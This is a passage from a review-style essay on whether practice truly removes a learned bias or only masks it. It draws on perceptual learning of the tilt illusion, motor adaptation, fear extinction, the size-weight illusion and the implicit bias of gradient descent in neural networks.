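In one of these experiments, six people spent six days judging which of the two patches was larger. The ring was the same as before, and both patches had the same tilt. When these people began the tilt task, their bias was only 2.12 degrees, about what the first group had reached after training, and a week of tilt practice barely changed it (1.81 degrees). Their threshold fell from 3.49 to 2.35 degrees during that week, so practice on size seemed to have reduced the illusion without much improving sensitivity to tilt.

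In the other experiment, five people compared the brightness of small dots at the centres of the patches and ignored the stripes. Their bias was 3.97 degrees at the start of the tilt task, and practice on tilt then reduced it to 2.57. Zhang and Li infer that the illusion shrinks when people attend to the patch, whichever feature they judge.

If practising on size reduced the tilt illusion, that would be strong evidence of a change in perception, because people who had never answered a question about tilt could hardly have formed a habit of correcting such answers. But the six people who practised on size were not tested on tilt first, so they can only be compared with other people, and illusions vary widely between individuals. The two groups differed by 1.85 degrees when they began the tilt task, which is only about one and a half times the standard error of that difference. The size group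 may just have had weak illusions to begin with.

Zhang and Li suggest that practice may reduce the illusion either by weakening the connections between cells that respond to the ring and cells that respond to the patch, or by teaching the brain to suppress its response to the ring. Either change would reduce the ring's influence instead of adding an opposite error. They point out that a lasting change in the connections might disturb how people see other things. Their experiments measured only behaviour, so they cannot show whether either change occurred.

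### Training with feedback and a mirrored surround

In *Specificity of tilt illusion reduction through perceptual learning*, Jeong, Han and Choi (2024) had students turn the central patch with the arrow keys until it looked exactly vertical or horizontal. They measured the illusion as the difference between this setting and true vertical or horizontal. Training lasted five days, with feedback after every trial.

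In one of the two experiments, 14 students trained with a surround at either 18 or 162 degrees and took tests with both surrounds before and after training. These angles are mirror images about the vertical, so the design is close to the example of surrounds A and B. The error fell with the trained surround (p = .001) but not reliably with the other (p = .366). The difference between the two changes was only just significant (p = .048).

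The students most resemble the learner in that example whose correction was tied to surround A, since their error with the mirror image did not reliably fall or grow. The match is loose, though, because with 14 people a moderate gain or loss on the untrained surround could easily have gone undetected. The students also spent half their trials on horizontal patches, which these surrounds affected less.

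The paper does not specify whether the errors were signed, and one of its results suggests they were not. In the other experiment, practice reduced the measured "degree of illusion" even for patches with no surround. Signed errors on such patches should average close to zero from the start, unless individuals have their own biases in what looks vertical. Unsigned errors would leave more room for improvement because they also include scatter. A person with a bias of 3 degrees and a scatter of 4 has an average unsigned error of about 4.1 degrees. Halving the scatter reduces this to about 3.1 degrees while the bias stays the same. Unsigned errors would also hide overcorrection, since someone who went from +3 to −3 degrees would appear unchanged.

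Jeong and colleagues take the lack of transfer as evidence that training changed perception. They argue that perceptual learning is specific to the trained stimuli, whereas learning to direct attention generalises. They also doubt that students used the feedback to find a rule that produced the right answers, because the improvement did not transfer.

An improvement limited to the trained surround could come from either a change in perception or a learned rule for adjusting answers. Each student trained with only one surround and received feedback on every setting, so the easiest rule to learn was something like "with this ring, stop a little further to the left", which gives no guidance for a ring that leans the other way. Testing students with a fainter ring at the trained angle could separate the two explanations, because those who always correct by the same amount would overcorrect.

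### Training without a surround

In their other experiment, Jeong and colleagues trained one group of ten on the illusion figure and another group of ten on bare patches. Practice on the illusion reduced the error for illusion figures (p < .001) but not for bare patches (p = .90). Practice on bare patches reduced the error for both bare patches (p = .001) and illusion figures (p = .004), although they write in the abstract that the illusion decreased only in the group trained on it. They attribute the second group's gain on the illusion to a general improvement in judging the central patch, and note that this gain was smaller than the first group's.

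Wilks, Rees and Schwarzkopf (2014), in *Dissociable Processes for Orientation Discrimination Learning and Contextual Illusion Magnitude*, had found no such benefit. Over three days, they trained eight people in one experiment and nine in another to judge the tilt of bare patches, with feedback. Sensitivity improved at the trained angle and, in the experiment with a later test, was still better about a month after the first session. The illusion did not change reliably in either experiment.

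In earlier work, people who discriminated tilt better also had weaker illusions. Wilks and colleagues calculated that if training preserved this relationship, the illusion should have shrunk by 5 to 8 degrees. Since it averaged only 6.2 degrees before training, it should have almost vanished. It did not, which counts strongly against the hypothesis that training preserves the relationship. But even with both groups combined, the experiments had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was at least 4.3 degrees, so they could easily have missed a fall of 2 degrees, which is about what Zhang and Li found after training with a surround.

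The two studies may therefore be compatible. Practice on bare patches might reduce the illusion by too little for Wilks and colleagues to detect. Or it might reduce only the scatter in people's judgments, which Jeong and colleagues could have counted as a smaller illusion if they used unsigned errors. Jeong and colleagues also had no untrained group, and judging 120 illusion figures in the first test may have been enough to produce some improvement in the second. The tasks differed too, since Wilks and colleagues used diagonal patches and asked people to choose between two answers.

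Evidence from a related illusion, which affects perceived motion rather than tilt, suggests that the effect is real. Zhang and Li describe an experiment in which people practised judging the direction of moving dots with nothing around the dots. Afterwards, surrounding dots that moved in another direction distorted their judgments less, but only for the trained task and direction.

### Better discrimination with a larger bias

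Training can also improve sensitivity while making a bias worse. In *Perceptual learning modifies untrained pursuit eye movements*, Szpiro, Spering and Carrasco (2014) showed people a cloud of dots that drifted 3 degrees above or below horizontal, and people turned a line to match the direction they saw. People tend to exaggerate such small angles. The six people who trained on this task answered 9.7 degrees on average at the start, and 16 degrees after three days of training without feedback.

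People had probably learned more than to turn the line further, because their eye movements also changed. In the tests, they followed the dots with their eyes, and the angle of these movements grew from 8.2 to 13 degrees, although they had kept their eyes still throughout training. Another six people, who had practised following the dots with their eyes without giving estimates, showed no reliable change in either measure. Training therefore seems to have changed a signal that both responses share. That signal need not come from an early stage of vision, and Szpiro and colleagues consider brain areas that combine visual and motor information a possible location.

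In Szpiro and colleagues' second experiment, six new people practised the estimation task and took tests of both estimation and discrimination. They became better at telling upward from downward motion, and their estimates became more exaggerated. The researchers suggest that exaggerating differences from the horizontal may help people sort directions into "up" and "down". *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance* (*PLoS Computational Biology*, 2025) also reports that distortions persisted or increased after training. It explains this with a mathematical model in which training makes the brain's representation of the stimulus more precise.

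In the tilt experiments, by contrast, Zhang and Li found that both bias and threshold fell without feedback. People could reduce the tilt illusion by ignoring the surround, but they could not reduce the exaggeration of motion near horizontal this way because it does not need a surround. Even in the tilt illusion, the two gains seem to be largely separate. Across the 20 people in the first two experiments, the percentage falls in bias and threshold had a correlation of only 0.07, although a sample of 20 could miss a moderate correlation.

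Another bias, serial dependence, also survived long practice. It pulls judgments of a stimulus towards the stimuli that came just before it. In *Serial dependence predicts generalization in perceptual learning*, Pinchuk-Yacobi, Sagi and Bonneh (2026) reanalysed more than 200,000 trials from people who had practised telling textures apart. Under some training conditions, the bias remained after eight days, although the earlier stimuli carried no useful information about the current one. They asked whether such traces of past stimuli help learning to generalise, and found that serial dependence predicts generalisation. If they are right, a bias can persist through training because it accompanies something useful.

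### Whether specificity is fixed

Learning may fail to transfer because of how people practised. Most experiments that tried to overcome specificity measured accuracy or thresholds, so they concern sensitivity and do not show whether the same methods would help the loss of a bias carry over to untrained inputs. They still matter for Jeong and colleagues' argument, because Jeong and colleagues treat specificity as a sign that perception itself has changed.

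Learning can be specific even to the way people give their answers. In the bisection task, people judge whether the middle of three parallel lines is off-centre. According to *Perceptual learning is specific beyond vision and decision making*, practice with push buttons did not improve performance when people moved the middle line with a computer mouse, or vice versa. In *Motor response specificity in perceptual learning and its release by double training*, Grzeczkowski, Cretenoud and colleagues (2019) then had ten people practise with the mouse for four days. Their improvement transferred to the other hand when they still moved the line with the mouse, but not to pressing the mouse's buttons, even with the trained hand.

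Something similar might happen with the tilt illusion. Zhang and Li had people respond with two keys in both training and testing, while Jeong and colleagues had them rotate the patch in both. Neither team checked whether the improvement appeared with another kind of response. If a person's bias disappears when they press keys but remains when they rotate a patch, they have not lost it. Szpiro and colleagues did make this kind of check by measuring eye movements, but the bias they tracked had grown.

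Grzeczkowski and colleagues overcame this specificity with double training, in which people practise a second task as well as the main one. In one version, people practised with the mouse on vertical lines and with buttons on horizontal lines. This allowed their learning with the mouse to improve their performance with the buttons.

The method, double training, comes from *Complete Transfer of Perceptual Learning across Retinal Locations Enabled by Double Training* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2008), which used it to transfer learning from one part of the visual field to another. *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity* reports that later experiments used a second task to transfer learning to new orientations too. The second task does not need to teach the skill that transfers, perhaps because stimulation and attention at the new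 place or orientation are enough for transfer.

The order of the tasks can matter. In *Double training promotes retinotopic transfer of category learning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught people to sort striped patches into four categories based on both the tilt and the width of the stripes. In this training, the patches always appeared on the same side of where people fixed their gaze. Three of the four groups also practised judging contrast on the other side. All groups then sorted patches on both sides without feedback.

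| Practice | People | Correct on the trained side | Correct on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 20 | 78% | 66% |
| Categories and contrast in alternation | 20 | 81% | 78% |
| Contrast first, then categories | 16 | 77% | 67% |
| Categories first, then contrast | 16 | 76% | 76% |

The last group had practised the categories on only one side, and the later task taught them nothing about categories, yet they could then sort patches equally well on the other side. Their learning was therefore general enough to apply there, but they would probably have failed to use it without the second task. Statistical support for complete transfer was moderate in this group and weak in the group that alternated. Liang and colleagues, whom Grzeczkowski and colleagues cite, have published contrary reports on double training.

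These results are another reason not to infer that early vision has changed just because learning is specific to the trained inputs. They also suggest that people who still show the tilt illusion with a new surround may have learned to ignore surrounds in general but not yet applied this to the new one. If so, a little exposure to the new surround might be enough to reduce the error.

Experimenters can also prevent some specificity from the start by varying features that do not matter to the task. In work publicised by the German news service idw in 2023, Manenti, Dizaji Satary and Schwiedrzik trained people to judge the orientation of stripes while varying the stripes' width. The learning transferred to new stimuli and locations, and the variation did not impair learning of the task itself. Simulations with artificial neural networks suggested that the learning transfers because varied practice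 teaches the learner to respond to orientation regardless of stripe width.

*Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning* (2025) found that learning transferred when training varied the phase of the stripes (the position of the light and dark bands within the patch), but not when it varied their contrast. Zhang and Li also randomised phase, but the gain in sensitivity in their experiment still did not fully transfer to a new centre angle. *The curriculum effect in visual learning* describes work by Ahissar and Hochstein in which brief exposure to an easy orientation task also greatly improved later transfer in a harder version.

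For the tilt illusion, the obvious extension is to vary the surround during training, with rings that slant to both sides and distort by different amounts. Turning every answer by the same amount in the same direction would then increase people's error on half the trials, as a fixed shift would have done in Moed's experiment with the Müller-Lyer figure. A correction tied to one surround would also help little. But people could still learn to move every answer towards the slant of the ring, by an amount that depends on how strong the ring looks. That rule would transfer to many new surrounds and leave the illusion intact. Tests with new surrounds would therefore need a second measure that people had not practised, such as the eye movements in the motion experiment.

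## Errors that return after correction: adaptation and extinction experiments

In adaptation and extinction experiments, researchers teach people or animals a response that will later be wrong, train it away, and then check whether it comes back. They know where this error came from because they created it, whereas with a visual illusion they have to work out what practice did to an error of unknown origin.

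### Prisms and rotated cursors

Prism glasses can shift everything a person sees by about 10 degrees to the right. Petitet, O'Reilly and O'Shea (2018), in *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation*, describe what happens when people point at targets while wearing them. At first people miss to the right, but they see where their finger lands and soon point accurately again. When they take the glasses off, they miss to the left because they are still compensating for the shift. This after-effect is a systematic bias that the experiment created. If people can see their hand, more pointing quickly corrects it, a stage called washout. In similar experiments on visuomotor rotation, people steer a cursor that moves at an angle to their hand. They learn to move the hand off to one side, and have to unlearn this when the cursor returns to normal.

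People can compensate in two ways, which Petitet and colleagues illustrate with a rifle whose misaligned sight makes every shot land 10 degrees to the right. The marksman can aim 10 degrees to the left of the target or realign the sight with the barrel. In the traditional account of prism adaptation, people re-aim early on, partly deliberately, but most of the after-effect comes from a slower, automatic realignment of their senses of where things are and where their hand is.

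An experimenter who tests washout only with the hand visible may wrongly conclude that the bias has gone. According to Petitet and colleagues, the after-effect can persist when people point without seeing their hand, even after their pointing with the hand in view has returned to normal. This may be partly because people who can see their hand can correct its path as it moves, which would hide a bias in their initial aim.

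The after-effect of prism exposure also has two parts that a single pointing test cannot separate. Blindfolded people point to one side of straight ahead, and people who watch a moving light misjudge when it is straight ahead of them. Immediately after exposure, these two errors add up to the total error in pointing at a target without sight of the hand. They seem to fade at different rates, so researchers have to test each one to know whether it has gone.

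### A fast process and a slow process

Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, tested whether a learned error would return by itself. Fourteen people held the handle of a robot arm and reached for targets 10 cm away. The robot pushed the hand sideways, with more force the faster it moved, and people learned to push back. After about 130 reaches, the robot reversed its push for 15 reaches, which brought the learned force down to zero or slightly below.

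For the next 95 reaches, the robot held the hand in a straight channel. The channel limited sideways drift to 0.6 mm, so people had almost no error to learn from, and the handle recorded how hard they pressed against the sides. Over the first 10 to 20 of these reaches, they began to press as if the original push were still there. The force then slowly faded. This return of a response after it has been unlearned is called spontaneous recovery. It occurred in both groups of seven people, which had experienced the two pushes in opposite orders.

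Smith and colleagues explain the recovery with two processes that learn from the same error. The fast process learns a lot from each error and forgets quickly, while the slow one learns little and forgets little. Behaviour is the sum of the two. With the values that best fitted the data, the model is:

error = f − (fast + slow)

next fast = 0.59 × fast + 0.21 × error

next slow = 0.992 × slow + 0.02 × error

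Here f is +1 during the original push, −1 during the reversed push and 0 when there is no push. A sum of 1 would cancel the original push completely. In the channel, the error is 0 whatever the person does.

Suppose someone makes 120 reaches against the original push and then three against the reversed one. Before the first reversed reach, the fast state is 0.14 and the slow state 0.58, so the error is −1 − 0.72 = −1.72. The fast state changes to 0.59 × 0.14 + 0.21 × (−1.72) = −0.28, while the slow state falls by only about 0.04. Repeating the calculation gives these values:

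| Stage | Fast | Slow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 120 reaches against the original push | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| After 3 reaches against the reversed push | −0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| After 5 reaches in the channel | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| After 8 reaches in the channel | −0.01 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| After 95 reaches in the channel | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

After the three reversed reaches, the person behaves as they did before the experiment, but only because two opposite states cancel. A perceptual distortion of +3 degrees and an answering habit of −3 would cancel in the same way, but here the correction fades within a few trials, and the state it was cancelling affects behavior again. The actual experiment used 15 reversed reaches, which would have reduced the slow state further, and the same equations then give a rebound of about 0.22.

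The model also suggests that practice should continue after the error first reaches zero. If the person in the table made ordinary reaches with no push instead of reaching in the channel, the error would reappear and peak at about 0.29. Both processes would learn from that error, and after 95 reaches the slow state would fall to 0.07, compared with 0.22 in the channel. In this model, enough ordinary practice removes the learned error, but the error first reaches zero long before that.

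A model with a single process cannot produce the rebound, because its only state is also zero when behaviour is at zero. Smith and colleagues also tested a model with separate processes for learning in each direction, but its basic form did not predict a rebound either.

The model also predicts that if the slow state is still positive when behaviour passes through zero, it should hold back learning in the opposite direction. In *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference*, Sing and Smith (2010) had five groups make between 13 and 369 reaches against a push in one direction before reversing it. They compared learning over 25 trials against each push, starting from zero both times. In the four groups that made at least 41 reaches before the reversal, people learned about 53% less against the reversed push than people had learned against the original one. The model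 predicted 54%, using values from the earlier experiment that were not fitted to the new data.

The fit does not establish that the brain has two separate systems. Smith and colleagues point out that the slow process might learn from the fast one instead of directly from the error, and behaviour alone could not reveal the difference. There may also be more than two processes. Petitet and colleagues describe prism experiments by Inoue and colleagues, who added a third, "ultraslow" process to explain why after-effects became more stable with up to 500 trials of practice. Pointing with the prism glasses on had stopped improving long before the 500th trial, so the compensation became harder to unlearn without any visible change in performance.

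### What faster relearning shows

The two-state model also explains savings, the faster relearning of an earlier adaptation, because the slow process retains most of its earlier learning. If the original push returns when the sum in the table is zero, compensation rises to 0.42 after one reach and 0.68 after five. During first learning, it was 0.23 after one reach and 0.39 after five, and took nearly 80 reaches to get to 0.68.

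However, people also relearn faster after a long washout without distortion, when both states should be close to zero. Sing and Smith acknowledge that their model cannot explain this. *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances to Explain Savings, Interference and Long-Term Motor Adaptation Effects* makes the same point about a wider class of models with fixed learning and forgetting rates.

One possibility is that people remember what worked last time. In *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects on explicit and implicit learning processes* (Avraham, Morehead and colleagues, 2021), 24 people reached with a cursor rotated by 45 degrees. On most trials they had to get the cursor to the target. On others the cursor was hidden, and they had to stop using any strategy and reach straight for the target. By the end of training, their hands deviated by 40.8 degrees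 on the ordinary trials but by only 17.3 degrees on the hidden ones. They could therefore switch off more than half of the compensation when asked.

After a long washout, people faced the rotation again. Early in this second round, they compensated by 18.7 degrees more than at the same stage of the first, but the gain came mainly from deliberate aiming. When they then reached without a strategy or a cursor, the after-effect was 3.5 degrees smaller than after the first round, so the automatic part of the learning had weakened.

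A second experiment removed any role for strategy by making the cursor always travel 15 degrees to one side of the target, whatever the hand did. People knew this and had to ignore the cursor, but their hands still drifted the other way, and none reported noticing. In the 16 people who did this twice, with a washout in between, the after-effect was 5 degrees smaller the second time. Fatigue probably doesn't explain this, because 16 others who continued without a washout showed no decline. Avraham and colleagues then looked at 13 earlier experiments and found the same weakening in most of them.

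Not all savings come from conscious memory, though. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* reports savings in a form of aiming that people are not aware of, but slower relearning in the recalibration of the movement itself. People may also learn more from each error when they meet a familiar distortion. Hadjiosif, Morehead and Smith (2023), in *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, note that experimenters can change how fast people learn, so savings need not mean that an old memory has resurfaced. In the two-state model, both states could be at zero while one of the learning rates, 0.21 or 0.02, had increased.

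Savings therefore shows that training left some trace, but the trace need not be the bias. Someone who remembers to aim left when the cursor is rotated may reach normally when it is not. The strict definition of removal rules out faster relearning, so this person would not meet it, even though they would make no errors in ordinary conditions. The same ambiguity arises when researchers use relearning speed to test retrained neural networks.

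Slower relearning doesn't prove that the learner has returned to their original state either. *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation* attributes the slowing to competition between memories. On that account, the person remembers both the distorted movements and the normal ones practised since, and the later memory interferes with the earlier one.

### Extinction and three forms of return

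Psychologists found a similar pattern much earlier in animals. A rat that repeatedly hears a tone before a shock soon freezes at the tone alone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the freezing stops, a process called extinction. Like the after-effect of prism glasses, the rat's fear is a learned response that has become inappropriate.

In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of such learning, the strength of the link between tone and shock determines the response, so extinction should erase the link by reducing that strength to zero. *The computational nature of memory modification* states that researchers now widely reject this prediction, and describes Mark Bouton's review of experiments in which the response came back after extinction. In renewal, the response returns when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened, most clearly when the animal goes back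 to where it learned the fear. In spontaneous recovery, the response returns with time. In reinstatement, it returns after the animal receives a few shocks without the tone. Bouton argues in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that extinction inhibits a response in a particular context and leaves the original learning in place.

*Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions targeted to its reactivation* describes an experiment on the return of fear after extinction. Rats that had learned to fear a shock went through a 30-minute extinction session. The researchers tested them one day later and again 28 days after that. Between the tests, one group stayed in their home cages, and another had a three-minute reminder of the extinction on days 7, 14 and 21. A third group had the short sessions but no extinction,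 to check whether the short sessions alone reduced fear.

An earlier experiment in the same paper had shown that extinction still held after a week but later faded. The reminders prevented the fear from recovering by the final test. So the correction was wearing off faster than the fear, and brief practice maintained the correction. The reduction in the tilt illusion, by contrast, lasted four months without practice, which shows that a correction can also be durable.

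Renewal depends on where learning, extinction and testing take place, and researchers label designs by those three places in order. In an ABA design, an animal learns in place A, undergoes extinction in place B and is tested back in A. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding in Alcohol- and Sucrose-Trained Male Rats* used signals for alcohol or sugar instead of shocks. The response returned reliably in the ABA design. In the ABC design, where the test took place somewhere new, it returned only in some rats, and the statistical evidence was weak. It did not return in the AAB design, where learning and extinction happened in the same place and the test happened in another.

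Changing the surroundings therefore does not always bring back the response, and a test in a new place could miss a response that the original place would still trigger. *Sound check, stage design and screen plot*, a methods paper on fear experiments, adds that researchers sometimes struggle to make the third place different enough from the other two. Animals may then show no renewal because the test place resembles the one where extinction happened.

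A response that passes one of these tests can still fail another. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf in aging mice* summarises earlier work in which damage to the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, prevented renewal but not reinstatement. Damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, prevented reinstatement but not renewal or spontaneous recovery. If the forms of return have different mechanisms, a response that has not returned after a month might still reappear after a single shock.

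### Attempts to weaken the original memory

Extinction may weaken the old memory as well as create a new one that competes with it. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* points out that the response usually returns only in part. Extinction also causes changes at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, that resemble a weakening of the connections behind the fear. The partial return alone doesn't establish that the old memory is weaker, since some of the correction may still be active at the time of the test.

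In 2009, Monfils and colleagues tried to weaken the fear memory further by changing the timing of extinction. Recalling a memory seems to make it changeable for a while, before the brain stores it again in a process called reconsolidation. They therefore gave rats a single reminder of the fear and carried out extinction during that period, hoping to alter the original memory itself. Schiller and colleagues later tested the idea in people who had learned to expect shocks with coloured squares. Showing them a single square without a shock ten minutes before extinction appeared to stop the fear from returning.

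*A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* reports that most later studies of people have not found this effect. In one study of 244 participants, fear returned whether or not people had received the reminder. *Are fear memories erasable?* describes two earlier failures by Kindt and Soeter, who used pictures of spiders. Because most later studies also did not find the effect, it is less convincing to say that those two failed only because the method does not work on things people fear easily.

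*Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size and skin conductance responses* reports a replication that measured fear by sweating in 68 people and by pupil size in 66. The replication had an 85% chance of detecting a halving of the fear memory. After unannounced shocks, fear returned equally for the signal with the reminder and the signal without it. The original experiment had 18 participants, and its conclusion came from separate tests of each signal. It did not report a direct comparison between the two, which is needed to establish that they differ.

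Results in rats also vary. In the first experiment of *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear within the reconsolidation window*, the reminder did not produce the expected benefit. The method may still work when the reminder makes the memory changeable, which it may not have done in these studies. But unless researchers can check this independently of whether the fear returns, they can explain away any failure. The procedure is therefore weak evidence that training can remove a learned response.

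### Reversing the size-weight illusion

When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. *Size, weight, and expectations* gives the most common explanation of this size-weight illusion: people judge weight relative to what they expect, and they expect larger things to weigh more. The illusion is very robust and occurs even when people lift the objects by strings. But if this explanation is right, the illusion depends on everyday learning, and different experience should change it.

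Flanagan, Bittner and Johansson (2008) had people practise over several days with blocks that were heavier the smaller they were. The size–weight illusion gradually shrank and then reversed, so that the larger of two equally heavy blocks felt heavier. The forces people used to lift the blocks adapted much sooner than their judgments of weight. *Mass Is All That Matters in the Size–Weight Illusion* also notes that grip and lift forces can adjust within as few as five trials. Someone can therefore lift an object with the right force and still misjudge its weight.

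The reversal shows that practice can change the expectation behind the illusion, but people still compare weight with an expectation, which now misleads them in the opposite direction. They may have replaced their old expectation or learned a second one for blocks that look like those in training. Testing them with unfamiliar objects of a different material could help distinguish these possibilities. A reversed illusion with these objects would suggest that their general expectation had changed, while the ordinary illusion would suggest that the old one had survived.

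A test after several months would be harder to interpret. If the ordinary illusion returned, the old expectation might have survived the training, or people might have learned it again from months of handling everyday objects, since larger ones are usually heavier.

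## A mathematical account of why an error survives on untrained inputs

People's judgments of the blocks they practised with cannot show whether they lost their old expectation about size and weight. The same problem arises with neural networks, because they usually have far more adjustable weights than their training examples can determine. Even a learner with two weights can show how an error disappears on a trained input but remains on others.

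### Many corrections fit the same answers

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, and the right answer is always x1. In the tilt illusion, x1 could stand for the true tilt of the patch and x2 for the slant of the ring around it. The learner multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

answer = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

Both weights start at 1, so the answer is x1 + x2 and the error is x2. The answer is right when there is no ring (x2 = 0), too high by 1 when a ring slants one way (x2 = 1), and too low by 1 when the ring is its mirror image (x2 = −1).

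The learner now trains on the single input (1, 1). The right answer is 1, and the learner starts by answering 2. Any two weights that add up to 1 correct this, but they give very different errors on other inputs:

| Weights | (1, 1), trained | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), before training | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
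| (0, 1) | 0 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

Only the weights (1, 0) remove the bias. With (0, 1), the learner ignores the patch and reports the ring's slant, but still scores perfectly on the trained input.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) analyses the general case, in which a linear model has more weights than training examples. If one set of weights fits the examples perfectly, many others do too, so the training method determines which set the model learns.

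### Which correction gradient descent finds

Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights at each step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For the squared error on one example, that direction is always a multiple of the input itself:

new weights = old weights − η × error × input

Here η is a small positive number that sets the step size. After any number of steps, the learner's weights equal the starting weights plus some combination of the training inputs.

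Two inputs are at right angles if multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products gives zero. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Adding multiples of the training inputs to the weights cannot change the answer to an input that is at right angles to all of them. *Direction Matters* (2020) points out that the same holds when each step uses only one or a few of the examples.

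In the example, with a step size of 0.1, the weights move from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9), then to (0.82, 0.82), and eventually to (0.5, 0.5). The error on the trained input is now 0. The error on (1, −1) is still −1, because that input is at right angles to the trained one. The error on (0, 1) has halved. The clean input (1, 0), which the learner used to get right, now has an error of −0.5.

To see why a correct answer went wrong, split (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), which points along the trained input, and (0.5, −0.5), which is at right angles to it. Before training, the errors on these two parts were +0.5 and −0.5, and they cancelled. Training eliminated the first and left the second. In general,

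error on an input after training = error before training on the part of it at right angles to all training inputs

Adding (1, −1) to the training set removes the bias everywhere, because the weights must now satisfy both w1 + w2 = 1 and w1 − w2 = 1, and only (1, 0) does. Adding the clean input (1, 0) instead would also work. Training on (0, 1) alone would be enough too, since the steps would change only the second weight and bring it to 0. A thousand different examples in which x1 equals x2 would remove no more of the bias than one. The bias disappears completely only if the difference between the starting weights and the correct ones is a linear combination of the training inputs.

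Gunasekar and colleagues describe the outcome geometrically. If training succeeds, gradient descent reaches the weights closest to the starting weights among all those that fit the examples, whatever the step size. The weights (0.5, 0.5) are 0.71 away from the starting weights (1, 1), while the weights that remove the bias are 1 away. So gradient descent makes the smallest change that fits the examples, and that change may leave the source of the error partly in place.

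Other training methods can produce different corrections. If the second weight learned nine times as fast as the first, training on (1, 1) would end at (0.9, 0.1), and the error on (1, −1) would be only −0.2. Gunasekar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, generalised differently from plain gradient descent.

How much the starting weights matter also depends on how error is measured. In classification, the usual measures keep falling as the weights grow and never reach zero. With long enough training, the learned part can become much larger than the starting weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) describes how the starting point can then stop mattering. But in a linear model, each step still changes the weights only by a combination of training inputs, so the score for an input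 at right angles to all of those inputs stays the same.

### From two weights to a network

A neural network's answer is not a simple weighted sum of its inputs. But if training changes the weights only slightly, the answer changes almost in proportion. For each input x, let g(x) list how much the answer would change if each weight increased a little. One step of gradient descent on training inputs a, b and so on then changes the answer at x by approximately

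−η × [error on a × K(x, a) + error on b × K(x, b) + …]

where K(x, a) is the sum of the products of matching numbers in g(x) and g(a). This measure of similarity is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the answers to two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, zero when their lists are at right angles, and negative when a change that raises one answer tends to lower the other. In the two-weight learner, g(x) is just x. The similarity of (1, 1) to itself is 2 and its similarity to (0, 1) is 1, which is why the answer to (0, 1) changed by half as much.

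If the kernel stays fixed, the trained answers depend linearly on the starting ones, as *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (2019) sets out for squared error. For a single training input a that the network learns perfectly, this gives

bias at x after training = bias at x before − s × bias at a before

where s = K(x, a) / K(a, a).

Suppose again that surround A causes a bias of +3 degrees and its mirror image B a bias of −3. After training with A alone, the bias with B is −3 − 3s. If s is 0, the bias stays at −3, as for the learner whose correction was tied to surround A. If s is 1, it becomes −6, as for the learner who made a constant counter-turn. It disappears only if s is −1, meaning that training raises the answer with B by as much as it lowers the answer with A. That would happen if training changed only the weights that carry the surround's influence.

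Greater similarity therefore helps when two inputs have errors in the same direction, as in most tests of transfer between line figures, and hurts when the errors are in opposite directions. A and B look alike except for the slant of the ring, so a network might well treat them as similar and get worse on B.

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) supports this approximation for networks with very many units in each layer, and *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) adds that the learning rate must be small. According to *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021), the kernel stays fixed during training only as the width goes to infinity. In ordinary networks, training also changes which inputs count as similar, so a correction on one input may start or stop affecting another. A short round of fine-tuning may change the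 weights so little that the formula is still a fair guide, but this needs checking in each case.

Networks also often contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that the fits with the smallest weights in such networks correspond to linear fits of only some of the training examples, and that the data can determine which ones. A list of the training inputs may therefore not show accurately what training has covered.

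### Fine-tuning that distorts good features

A network's earlier layers turn an input into features, and its final layer combines these into an answer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to adapt a pretrained network to a new task. Linear probing trains only the final layer, while full fine-tuning changes every layer.

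The main results are proved for a network with two linear layers. The updates to the first layer are again combinations of the training inputs, so training does not change the features of an input that is at right angles to all of the training inputs. The network's answer for that input can still change because all inputs share the final layer.

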